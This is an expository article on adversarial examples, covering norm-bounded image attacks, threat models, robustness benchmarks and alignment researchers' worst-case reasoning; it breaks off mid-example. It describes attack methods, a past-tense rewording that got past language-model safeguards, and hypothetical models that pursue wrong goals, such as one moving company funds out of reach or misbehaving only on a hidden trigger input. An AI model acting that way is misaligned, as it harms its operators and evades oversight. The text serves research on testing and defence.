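# Unrestricted and semantic adversarial examples: testing AI systems against any input

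## Adversarial examples and the limit on small changes

An adversarial example is an input that a person or search program has chosen because it makes a machine-learning model fail. In the familiar case, a neural network labels a photo correctly, an attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the network then returns a different label, often with high confidence. Two groups of researchers, one including Battista Biggio and the other Christian Szegedy, described such attacks in 2013. Ian Goodfellow coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write Szegedy's paper. Goodfellow (2018) recalls in a conference lecture, *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, that until about 2013 image classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes that few researchers cared about contrived ones.

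An adversarial example does not have to be a small change to an existing input. Goodfellow counts as one a phone photo of an apple in a mesh bag, a deliberately odd setting, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". Most research since 2013 has nevertheless given the attacker a starting image and a numerical limit, called the perturbation budget, on how much to change it. Testing a system against any input at all means giving up that limit, which makes testing much less convenient.

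### How tiny changes add up

A classifier is a function that takes an input, here a list of pixel values, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights. During training, a program computes a loss, written L, by comparing the classifier's output with the correct label. The loss is close to zero when the classifier gives the correct label a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. The program then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker instead leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to increase the loss.

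A norm measures the size of a change. If d lists the change to each pixel, the maximum norm of d is the largest change to any single pixel, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With x for the starting image, y for its correct label and ε for the budget, the standard problem is:

maximise L(x + d, y) over d, subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε

An attack that keeps to this constraint is called norm-bounded. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found these rules in well over fifty papers on defences.

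A linear classifier shows why the problem has solutions. Suppose the classifier sorts greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, 100 pixels by 100, into 3s and 7s. Pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. The classifier multiplies each of the 10,000 values by a weight, either +0.05 or −0.05, and adds up the products and a constant to get a score s. It returns "7" if s is above zero and "3" if s is below, and it assigns "7" a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct label. If a picture of a 7 has a score of 2, the classifier assigns "7" a probability of 88%, and the loss is 0.13.

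The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.01 (a limit in the maximum norm), which is between two and three of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, but ten thousand of them lower it by 5, from 2 to −3. The probability of "7" drops to 5%, the loss rises to 3.05, and the classifier returns "3" for a picture that still looks like the same 7. If the attacker instead chose at random whether to lighten or darken each pixel, the score would typically move by only about 0.05. In a picture of 100 pixels, even the best attack could lower the score by only 0.05.

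Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave this explanation in general form in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). If n pixels have weights of average size m, the attack moves the score by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of pixels while the maximum norm of the change stays at ε. They tested the attack on a real linear classifier of 3s and 7s with ε = 0.25, and the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A change that large is visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

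Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that deep networks, though not linear, were close enough to linear for the same method to work, and it did. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient, which is how steeply the loss rises or falls with each pixel, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) instead used projected gradient descent, which takes many smaller steps and, after each one, returns any pixel outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. When they ran it from 100,000 random points around a single image, the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that a gradient search seldom misses a nearby input with a much higher loss.

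A model's accuracy under a particular attack is only an upper bound on its accuracy under the worst attack, so a high score does not prove that the model is robust. Finding the worst attack is NP-hard, which means it is computationally out of reach in general. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported.

### What the limit does for the researcher

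To score an attack, a researcher needs the correct label for the attacked image, but no dataset contains that image. People could label each one by hand, but this is slow and expensive. If the budget keeps d small enough, x + d shows whatever x showed, so the researcher can copy the label of x. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation. A program can then attack every image in a test set, compare the outputs with the copied labels and report a percentage without anyone looking at the images.

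In the 2018 lecture, Goodfellow says that the ideal would be to test on all possible inputs, but that there is no way to label them all. He says ε should be as large as it can be without changing what the picture shows. Many readers took the small budget to mean that attacks should be invisible, which he calls a misconception.

The choice of norm serves the same purpose. Among the handwritten digits that Goodfellow compares, the closest pair of different digits in the Euclidean norm, a 4 and a 9, are 2.83 apart. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moves an image 4.8 from the original, yet a 4 is still clearly a 4. A Euclidean limit large enough to allow this noise would therefore also let an attacker turn a 4 into a 9 while "4" was still counted as the correct answer. In the maximum norm, the noise is the smaller change, at 0.3 compared with 0.76 for the closest pair of different digits.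 For this reason, most work on images uses the maximum norm.

Even when the changes are small, the label copied from the original image can be wrong for the attacked one. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues showed people attacked images that had fooled their best model. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photos in ten categories, and each pixel could change by at most 8/255 of its range, the usual limit. From this small study they estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels, so people score only about 90%. Their projections for larger models and training sets level off near the same figure. Wrong labels therefore account for part of the gap between current models and a perfect score on this benchmark.

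The reported percentage is also only partly a worst-case measure. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, points out that the attacker chooses the worst change to each image but not the images themselves. An attacker who can also choose the starting image needs to find only one failure and can then send it repeatedly.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm-bounded problem as a toy problem that would be easy to score, not as a description of real attackers, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder problems. This account comes from Gilmer and colleagues, who include Goodfellow. By 2018 the best solutions did not seem to carry over, and Gilmer and colleagues objected that hardly any real attacker works under such a limit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) grant that the setting is highly limited but still think it useful,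 because its rules are precise enough for an experiment to refute a claim and because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against a freer attacker too. However, a model that withstands small changes may still fail against large ones.

### Training on attacks, and what the attacker knows

The main defence is adversarial training, which means training a model on failures that an adversary has found in it. The program attacks the current model, adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, attacks the changed model, and so on. Mądry and colleagues write this as one problem inside another:

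minimise, over the weights, the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(x + d, y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε ]

The part in square brackets is the attack, and the minimisation around it is the training. In 2014 experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut a digit classifier's error under the fast gradient sign method from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random changes of ±ε to each pixel left the error at 86.2%, as we would expect from the coin-toss attacker above.

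Robustness has improved since then, but slowly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 budget. An ordinary model scores 94.78% on clean images and 0% under attack. The 2017 model of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% under attack. The best entry as of April 2026, from Bartoldson and colleagues, scores 73.71% and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images.

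The protection also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models from four RobustBench tracks with undefended ones. On clean images, the defended models averaged 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points below the best undefended model, depending on the track. Some of that gap comes from older or smaller designs, but the defended models still averaged 3.5 to 17.5 points below undefended models of the same or a similar design. More than a decade after the first attacks, *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes even this toy problem as largely unsolved.

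All such figures depend on what the attacker knows. In a white-box test, the attacker has the complete model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box test, the attacker cannot see the model's internals and can at most send inputs and observe outputs. Researchers use "black-box" so loosely that Goodfellow asks authors to specify the access they allow.

Inputs that fool one model often fool another, so a black-box attacker can train a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting inputs against the target. In one experiment that Goodfellow's lecture reproduces, images built to fool four networks reduced the accuracy of a fifth, which the attackers had not used, to at most 6%. Secrecy helps a defended model somewhat. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 64% accuracy against transferred attacks, compared with 46% in their own white-box tests.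 Carlini and colleagues nonetheless recommend assuming a white-box attacker, following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a defence should not rely on keeping its design secret.

### Dropping the limit

Adversarial training prepares a model for the changes that the training attack was allowed to make, but larger changes can also leave the correct answer the same. In *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, Hosseini and Poovendran (2018) shifted all the colours in each CIFAR-10 photo by the same amount around the colour wheel, sometimes also making them stronger or paler, while keeping the brightness of every pixel. The object typically keeps its outline and shading but has the wrong colours, and the pixel-by-pixel change is very large. With up to 1,000 random tries per photo, the attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained model from 87.3% to 8.4%.

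In a semantic adversarial example, the attacker changes a meaningful property of the input, such as pose, lighting, colour or wording, without changing the correct answer.

An unrestricted adversarial example need not be close to any starting input, and it may not have one. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) trained a program to produce new handwritten digits and searched its output for ones that a target classifier got wrong. People label one of these images 0, but the classifier labels it 7. The classifier had a mathematical guarantee against small changes to most test images, but the guarantee did not apply to this digit because it was not made by changing a test image.

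In their definition, an unrestricted adversarial example is any legitimate image that the classifier labels incorrectly. A norm-bounded example must also lie within ε of a test image that has the same correct label and that the classifier labels correctly. Every norm-bounded example is therefore also an unrestricted one.

For a newly made digit there is no label to copy. When Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest without input limits, they had to plan for human judges to look at every submitted image. The norm limit had settled other matters too, such as where to search and what to count as a failure. Without it the tester has to settle them separately, roughly in this order:

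1. Decide what the adversary may do. A threat model states what the adversary wants, knows and is able to do, and the inputs it permits make up the action space, which may include every possible input.
2. Say what counts as failure. For a classifier this is usually a wrong label. For a system that acts or writes, it may be an unacceptable output, one that the system must never produce whatever the input.
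3. Find the correct answer for inputs that nobody has labelled.
4. Search for failures, whether by inviting people to compete, varying simulated scenes, transforming or generating images, or optimizing directly against a learned score.
5. Judge the finds and report them. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of targets, for which the judge records a failure, so it depends on who or what the judge is.
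6. Repair the system, by training it on the failures or by letting it abstain from answering, and then attack it again.

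## Deciding what the adversary may do

A tester who drops the perturbation budget still has to decide which inputs the adversary may use. A spammer gains nothing by getting an email without an advertisement past a filter, so a test made up of such emails would measure a danger nobody faces. But allowing only emails that differ from an old one by a few characters would miss most of what spammers do.

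Gilmer and colleagues sort action spaces by what must stay true of the input, and by whether the attacker chooses the starting point or must work from an example drawn at random. Their five classes range roughly from most to least restrictive. They looked for a real system to match each class, because they think anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should be able to name at least one real system it fits.

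### Five classes of attacker

An attacker limited to *indistinguishable perturbations* receives a random example and may change it only in ways a person could not detect. Norm-bounded research comes closest to this class. Gilmer and colleagues searched for a product or service whose attackers face this limit and, as of July 2018, had found none. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, which makes an attack easier to deny and may keep it unnoticed for longer, but one who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one or start from a different example.

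*Content-preserving perturbations* may be as large as the attacker likes, as long as they preserve the content. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get it past software that looks for copies of the broadcast. The stream must still show that match, but the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will tolerate odd cropping or a thick border. Pirates have re-filmed television screens and hidden films inside 360-degree videos.

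An attacker restricted to *non-suspicious inputs* may submit anything a person would take for real. Suppose cameras compare visitors' faces with a list of banned people, while guards who do not know those faces watch for odd behaviour. A banned visitor may wear any disguise that passes for an ordinary, mostly uncovered face. Gilmer and colleagues call this case plausible but cite no actual intrusion. Their other example is a voice assistant that obeys commands hidden in an innocent-sounding advertisement. This example fits the class only if the assistant does not answer aloud and somebody is in the room to hear.

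Spam is a *content-constrained input*, meaning the spammer may write any message that delivers the advertisement. Some spammers put the advertisement in an image they compose from scratch to defeat the filter, so there is no original image to measure a distance from. Malware authors have similar freedom, since their program only has to run and do its damage.

A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can hold anything up to the camera, because nobody else is watching. Gilmer and colleagues class this as an *unconstrained input* and point to a reported attack on the iPhone X. The thief still has to build a physical object, but Gilmer and colleagues treat such practical limits separately. Alignment researchers also start from unconstrained inputs, for largely different reasons.

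The class of inputs available to the adversary depends on the surroundings as well as on the model. If the guards go home, the banned visitors no longer have to look like ordinary people, and the inputs to the same cameras become unconstrained. The difficulty of defence also depends on who moves first. If attackers settle on a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train a model to recognise them. Research on defences usually assumes the order that is harder for the defender, who commits to a model before the attacker designs inputs against it.

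### Stop signs, shifted pictures and the test set

Papers on small perturbations often cite a self-driving car that misreads a subtly altered stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues reply that an attacker who wants a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag over it. This works every time, in any light and from any angle, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Wind already blows signs down, so a car has to cope with missing signs however good its detector is. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about traffic cameras. A driver who wants to avoid a ticket would do better with a spray that overexposes photographs of the number plate than with a plate that only software misreads, because a person may review the photograph.

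This argument about the attacker's effort is convincing for the stop sign. Even Carlini and colleagues, who defend norm-bounded research, doubt that many people have a financial motive to harm self-driving cars. But a fallen sign is not a classifier's mistake, since there is no longer a sign to recognise. Spammers and pirates have no equivalent shortcut and must fool a model, though they need not limit themselves to small changes.

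They also object that a norm is a poor measure of what people notice. If a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels has a black left half and a white right half, shifting it sideways by one pixel flips one column of 224 pixels between black and white. Hardly anyone would notice the shift, yet its maximum norm is 1, more than thirty times the 8/255 budget. Its Euclidean norm is about 15, compared with only 7 for changing every pixel by 8/255. A larger budget does not solve the problem, because images at the same distance from an original range from nearly identical to plainly different.

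The objection is decisive against papers that justify the budget by invisibility. It does not affect Goodfellow's reason, which was to keep the copied label correct, because a budget can do that even if it excludes many harmless changes.

In the *test set attack*, the attacker submits ordinary, unmodified examples until the model gets one wrong. Every defence that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed is vulnerable, because each makes some errors on its test set, and many of the defences increase the number of errors. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that reports whether a photo shows a hot dog, did much the same for fun and posted its mistakes on Twitter. The objects that fooled it included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume. Even a very low error rate may not make a model secure. In earlier work on an artificial dataset, Gilmer and others showed that an adversary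 could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that researchers should presume a defence makes a system less secure if it raises the error rate on ordinary inputs.

Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors here and sets out his own view in a separate subsection. What share of all possible inputs a model gets wrong matters little for security, he argues. It matters more whether the errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. The fast gradient sign method picks out a single point near each image, a vanishing share of all inputs, and in most undefended models that point is very likely to be an error. Goodfellow would choose between two models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. If attackers send a share p of the inputs, the defended model makes fewer errors overall when:

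p × (accuracy gained under attack) > (1 − p) × (accuracy lost on ordinary inputs)

In one cited comparison, a defended model outperforms the undefended one when attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time and use the attack from the test.

Which view fits depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who needs only one failure of any kind can use the test set attack. But if the attacker needs a filter to pass a particular photograph, the filter's mistakes on other photographs don't help.

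### An experiment on handwritten digits

Gilmer and colleagues also tried a looser action space on the strongest defence then available for MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The defence was a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and many attempts to break it under that rule had failed. Gilmer and colleagues instead allowed any change that left the original digit clearly readable. To apply this rule automatically, they counted every pixel with a value above 0.7, and every pixel within two steps of one, as foreground, and let the attacker change the other pixels by any amount. The network's accuracy fell to 0%.

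These changes were very large in every norm. A budget large enough to include them would also include pictures of other digits, so better defences against norm-bounded attacks are unlikely to stop this attack.

Another attack needed no access to the network's weights, design or training data. A program drew a line at a random angle across the digit, submitted the result and tried again until the network made a mistake. The median number of queries was 6. If every try had the same chance of success, that chance would be roughly one in nine.

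Gilmer and colleagues found the 0% unsurprising, and it does not count as a break of the defence. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack refutes a defence only if it stays within the defence's stated threat model, though they regard attacks from outside it as useful evidence of how well the defence works in practice. MNIST also makes the attack easy because much of each image is empty background. Still, the result shows that robustness at 0.3 gives little protection against an attacker who only has to keep the digit readable.

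### The case for keeping a budget

Suppose that a freer attacker may do everything that a norm-bounded attacker may do, and more. If S is the set of small changes and S′ is a larger set that contains it, then:

accuracy under the worst attack in S′ ≤ accuracy under the worst attack in S

A model that gets 74% of test images right under the worst small changes cannot do better than 74% on those images when the attacker may also make large ones. Rando and colleagues describe robustness to changes within the norm limit as necessary but not sufficient for robustness more generally. This also helps to identify faulty tests. If a defence appears more robust against an attacker with strictly more freedom than against a more restricted one, the tester has not found the best attacks. Gilmer and colleagues call this hardness inversion and found worrying examples in published papers.

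The precise rules that Carlini and colleagues value also make results comparable. An attacker with no limits could defeat any defence by altering the network's weights or replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Under a budget, two laboratories that both measure the average worst loss, or both measure the average size of the smallest change that causes an error, are at least estimating the same thing.

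Carlini and colleagues give two reasons to study defences even without a real attacker. One is to learn how a system behaves in the worst case. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion, but an adversary who searches for it may find it quickly. The other is to compare machines with people. Even where a network beats people on ordinary inputs, an adversary can often reduce its accuracy to that of random guessing, which suggests that networks and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways. Goodfellow adds, in a footnote to the Gilmer paper, that small-norm research that exposes basic shortcomings of deep networks is useful basic science and may later matter for security.

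Gilmer and colleagues accept much of this. They ask researchers either to adopt a realistic threat model or to give a reason other than security for studying small changes. The dispute is therefore mostly about what researchers can conclude about real attacks from a good score under a budget.

The same dispute has since arisen over large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Most tests of these models put no limit on how far the attacker may change the input. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue that limits reflect what attackers can do in practice. They also argue that limits make a test informative, because an attacker without them can usually get past any defence.

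In image research, testers can check their test of a defence by giving the attacker an unlimited budget. Such an attacker can replace the whole image with another, so if the defence still appears to hold, the test is flawed. Schwinn and colleagues found that, as of early 2025, this check did not work for language models, because automatic attacks often failed even with no limit on the input, while people working by hand still succeeded. A failed automatic attack was therefore weak evidence that a model was robust.

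They propose that some researchers work on small problems with clear answers. For example, a developer might train a model to reveal a key only when the prompt contains a hidden trigger, and challenge others to extract the key. Everyone knows in advance that a successful prompt exists, and nobody has to judge whether text is harmful. This proposal restricts the attacker's goal but not the input, so it supports well-defined problems in general more than it supports norm constraints. Rando and colleagues similarly argue that if researchers cannot make progress on carefully scoped problems, there is little hope for progress on vaguer ones.

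Schwinn and colleagues also raise the main objection to their own proposal, that success on a simplified problem can create a false sense of security. Image defences that do well under a norm limit may fail against weather, stickers or colour shifts. Rewriting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to get past most leading language models, a weakness that people found after automatic attacks had missed it.

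### How much robustness carries over to other attacks

Several experiments have measured whether training on norm-bounded attacks helps against other kinds. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on five types of attack and then tested every copy against all five. The pictures came from 100 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Three of the attack types limit a norm of the pixel changes. The fourth warps the picture as if it were printed on rubber, and the fifth alters the numbers that a JPEG file stores in place of pixels. Kang, Sun and colleagues used six or seven strengths of each type, for a total of 32 attacks.

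Training on strong warps generally improved accuracy against strong warps but reduced it against every other type. Compared with training on maximum-norm attacks, training with a Euclidean budget gave slightly lower accuracy against those attacks and higher accuracy against everything else.

Much the same group then built a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, from attacks that defenders are not supposed to train on. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) describe its first version, for which they trained 48 models, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*. Its main score covers six attacks: warps, JPEG changes, fog, snow, a noise texture, and pixel changes whose total size is limited. For each attack, they divide a model's accuracy by that of a model trained on the attack, then multiply by 100. A score of 100 means the model does as well as one whose developer knew the attack in advance.

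| Training | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Score against maximum-norm attacks | Score against six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| Maximum norm, up to 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Maximum norm, up to 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Maximum norm, up to 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Euclidean norm, up to 2400/255 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training at 4/255 triples the score against unseen attacks, so some robustness does carry over. But as the training budget grows from 4/255 to 16/255, the score against maximum-norm attacks rises by 17 points while the score against unseen attacks falls by almost 5. A researcher who tested only with the maximum norm would mistake this for progress. Training on both norms at once took twice as much compute as Euclidean training alone, but raised the best score against unseen attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9.

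A rewritten version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) extended the benchmark to 19 attacks and used eight of them for the main score. One attack overlays rings like wood grain, another scatters coloured polygons, and a third adds snowflakes. Each has adjustable settings, such as the brightness of each snowflake, and a program uses gradients to find the settings that most mislead the model. Because the settings have limits, these attacks are unforeseen but not unrestricted. The researchers also ran a study with people to check that the pictures kept their meaning.

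This version reports plain accuracy, averaged over the eight attacks, on the full ImageNet dataset. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 1.6%. Training with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 raises this to 10.0%, and Euclidean training to 13.9%. The maximum-norm model scores 38.9% under a maximum-norm attack of 4/255, so only a small part of its robustness extends to the eight other attacks. Transfer looks better on the smaller images of CIFAR-10, where Kaufmann and colleagues report 41.5% for maximum-norm training and 45.8% for Euclidean training.

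Maximum-norm training lowers the ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet photos from 76.1% to 54.5%. By Goodfellow's rule, the training is still worthwhile if attackers send more than about 36% of all inputs and use maximum-norm attacks of 4/255, against which the ordinary network gets nothing right. If they use the eight unseen attacks instead, the threshold is 72%. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they seldom are, but few deployed systems receive most of their inputs from attackers.

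The benchmark also bears on the claim that norm-bounded robustness is necessary. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer network trained without any attacks, gets 0.0% right against the maximum-norm attack and 19.2% against the eight unseen ones, almost twice the score of the maximum-norm ResNet-50. The newer network is more advanced in several other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on attacks, but it does show that a model can resist some large changes while having no resistance to small ones. An attacker with full control of the pixels would defeat such a model with small changes, as the inequality above implies. But an attacker who works through a camera, with stickers or lighting, may not be able to set pixels so precisely. If a defender faces only that kind of attacker, the norm-bounded score may be the wrong thing to improve.

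Some of the conflict between kinds of robustness may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, analyse an artificial task in which one pixel is a strong clue to the correct answer and many others are weak clues. A model that relies on the strong clue can withstand small changes to every pixel, but an attacker can defeat it by shifting the picture up to three pixels in each direction, so that the clue could land in any of 49 places. A model can resist these shifts by ignoring all 49 places and relying on the weak clues, but then small changes to many pixels add up, as they did in the linear classifier of 3s and 7s. They prove that the two kinds of robustness are almost mutually exclusive in this task. Real photographs contain more than one strong clue, so the proof shows that such a conflict is possible, but not how severe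 it is in practice.

On this evidence, a good norm-bounded score is some reason to expect better results against other attacks, but a poor predictor of how much better. Methods that train for unseen attacks improve on these results, but a developer who wants to know how well a system handles snow, cropping or stickers has to test it on them.

### Choosing an action space for a content filter

Gilmer and colleagues recommend starting from attacks that people already carry out. They praise a study of spam filters whose authors noticed that spammers deliberately misspell telltale words, and then built a filter to withstand that trick. Suppose that a social network wants to test a filter that stops users from posting intimate photographs of other people without consent. Combined with the advice of Carlini and colleagues on threat models, this approach leads to six steps:

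1. **Name the attacker and the aim.** A former partner wants a photograph to stay online long enough for the victim's acquaintances to see it. Only one kind of error helps this attacker, which is a prohibited image that the filter lets through. A blocked holiday photo is a cost to users, and the network should count it separately.
2. **Look for ways around the model.** If the attacker can post a link to the same photograph on another site, a more robust image filter will not help, and the network should deal with links first.
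3. **Write down what has to survive.** The victim must remain recognisable, so the action space is every content-preserving change, including crops, borders, stickers, mirror images and heavy colour filters. A troll who wants to post any shocking image at all has a wider choice, and the network should test for that attacker separately.
4. **Decide who picks the starting image.** The former partner may have dozens of photographs and need only one to get through. The test should therefore include unaltered photographs, and count an attacker as successful if any one of the set passes.
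5. **Set the attacker's knowledge and number of tries.** If the network bans an account after one blocked upload, an attacker may get only a few tries, though new accounts would provide more. Simple random changes deserve a test under that limit, since six tries were typically enough against the digit classifier. A white-box test is also worth running, in case the filter's design leaks.
6. **Build the test and keep part of it back.** The network sorts the permitted changes into families and leaves at least one family out of training, so that its score reflects tricks the filter has never met. It can add a norm-bounded attack as a cheap check that allows comparison with other models, and report that result on its own. When moderators or users flag a trick that no family covers, it goes into the next round of tests.

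## Why alignment researchers count every possible input

Gilmer and colleagues widen the action space only as far as a real attacker would go. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, often begin with every input a system could ever receive. They are mostly concerned with future systems powerful enough for one bad action to be a disaster. Paul Christiano, one of these researchers, set out much of the case in a 2018 essay on worst-case performance. In outline, it runs as follows:

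1. A powerful enough system could do irreversible harm in a single failure, so good average performance does not make it safe.
2. Once the system is in use, something will search its inputs for failures, whether or not anyone intends it. It may be a hostile person, a world more varied than any test, or an optimizer that is trying to raise a learned score.
3. None of these has to respect a perturbation budget.
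4. A developer who wants to rule out such a failure therefore has to consider every input the system could meet, including those that look nothing like the test cases.

### Why a low failure rate is not enough

Taylor and colleagues (2016) propose aiming for a guarantee that a system makes no significant mistakes after some initial period. They admit that this may seem extreme for most uses of machine learning, but consider it essential where a small mistake could be catastrophic.

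Daniel Ziegler, who led work on adversarial training at Redwood Research, explains why supervision alone may not provide this in an interview with Filan, *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*. Even if developers could perfectly score everything a system does in training, the scoring might take many people or many runs of the model, making it impractical to repeat for every action after release. The trained system would then have to get things right by itself every time, or very nearly every time.

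A simple calculation by Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, shows how little a clean test record proves. Suppose a system passes n tests without a failure and then receives m more inputs of the same kind in use. If every failure rate between 0 and 1 seemed equally likely before the tests, then:

probability of at least one failure in use = m / (m + n + 1)

After a million clean tests, the probability of at least one failure in a billion uses is 99.9%. To reduce that to 1%, the developer would need about 99 clean tests for every use. The starting assumption is pessimistic because it gives no weight to the possibility that the system never fails, but the formula is also optimistic because it assumes that inputs in use resemble the tests.

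The result depends heavily on one failure being enough to cause a catastrophe. If a catastrophe requires d separate failures, Hubinger finds that its probability is roughly the single-failure probability raised to the power d, so a 10% risk falls to 0.1% when three failures are needed. A developer who can contain the first few failures therefore needs a guarantee much less.

### What does the searching

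An attacker deliberately searches for inputs that make a system fail and, like the spammers and pirates, makes whatever changes work. Ordinary use can also turn up such inputs, because a widely used system encounters a great many situations, some of which no tester imagined.

An optimizer is a less familiar adversary. Developers often train a chatbot to raise the score of a reward model, a second model trained to predict human approval. If the reward model overrates some strange kind of text, training tends to push the chatbot towards it, even if nobody intends an attack. The text need not resemble anything people rated to train the reward model.

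*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues against relying on AI systems to become more robust as they become more capable. Superhuman game-playing systems such as AlphaZero proved highly vulnerable to adversaries, and so did language models, which are more general but were less capable. Skill therefore does not automatically bring robustness, and worst-case performance may keep lagging behind average performance, though these examples do not show that it will.

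### Benign and malign failures

No system can perform well on every input, and Christiano does not ask for that. He distinguishes benign failures, which come from incompetence, from malign failures, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal. Suppose an AI system that handles a company's payments receives a payment in a currency it has never seen. The failure is benign if the system stops working or uses the wrong exchange rate, but malign if it has learned to maximise the money under its own control and uses the confusion to move funds out of the company's reach.

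Christiano asks for worst-case safety only against malign failures. Incompetence does not usually push events in any particular direction, whereas a malign failure applies the system's intelligence to doing damage. The narrower aim also makes him more hopeful, for two reasons. He thinks that an overseer considerably smarter than the model could realistically recognise a malign output on seeing it, so developers would have a definite target: a model that never produces an output this overseer would call catastrophic. (How to define such outputs is a separate problem.)

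His other reason is that training makes a part of a model intelligent only if that part does something on the training data. A malign failure needs intelligence, so it must use parts that are also active during training, along with some check for when to misbehave. Researchers who could read the model's internal workings might find that check on ordinary data, without finding the input that triggers it.

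The two kinds of failure can be hard to distinguish. A system might predict what people want and then search all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the error is one of incompetence, but the search then optimizes for something people do not want. Christiano hopes that the two kinds of failure would stay distinct in systems built to accept correction rather than to find the best possible strategy, but he calls this hope highly speculative. The narrower standard also leaves out some serious accidents. An incompetent controller of a chemical plant could kill people without having a wrong goal, and ordinary safety engineering would still have to prevent that.

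### A search that keeps getting harder

The natural way to find and remove malign failures is adversarial training, with a second model as the adversary. Christiano's main worry is that some failures will probably remain however hard the adversary searches. He gives the hypothetical example of a model whose Nth failure takes 2^N seconds to find.

At that rate, the tenth failure takes about 17 minutes to find, the twentieth takes 12 days and the twenty-fifth takes more than a year. A team that searches for a year finds 24 failures. With a thousand times as much computing power, it would find only ten more.

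Now suppose the developer releases a million copies of the system for a year. If ordinary use uncovered failures as efficiently as the team's search, the copies would run into 44 of them, including 20 that the team never saw. If ordinary use were a thousand times less efficient, they would still run into 34. Nobody has measured such a rate for a real system, and the doubling is only an illustration. But whenever failures become rapidly harder to find, extra testing finds few new ones, and a large deployment can easily expose more than the testers found.

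Christiano also considers verification, which means proving that no input makes the system misbehave, and transparency, which means understanding how the model works internally. Verification needs a precise definition of misbehaviour, and nobody knows how to write one for most of what people care about.

An early reader objected that testers have to find every way a system could fail, because a single failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe. The reader granted that an adversary with enough information might find them all, but said nobody would have a strong argument that it had. The reader also doubted that verification was feasible, because a worst-case guarantee would take far more queries to the model than training did.

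Christiano replied that verification might add little to the cost of training if the safety property is easy to satisfy and the useful behaviour is hard to learn. This is a reasonable answer about verification, but it does not tell testers who rely on search how to know when the search is complete. Christiano also names the difficulty of achieving good worst-case performance as one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with current methods might prove impossible.

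### Inputs that a tester cannot fake

Even a tester who knows exactly what would make a model fail may be unable to produce it. Christiano's example, which he calls simple but silly, uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge. It is the product of two large primes that nobody has found. Suppose a model works like this:

1. It looks in each input for two numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is RSA-2048.
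2. If it finds them, it behaves badly.
3. Otherwise, it behaves well.

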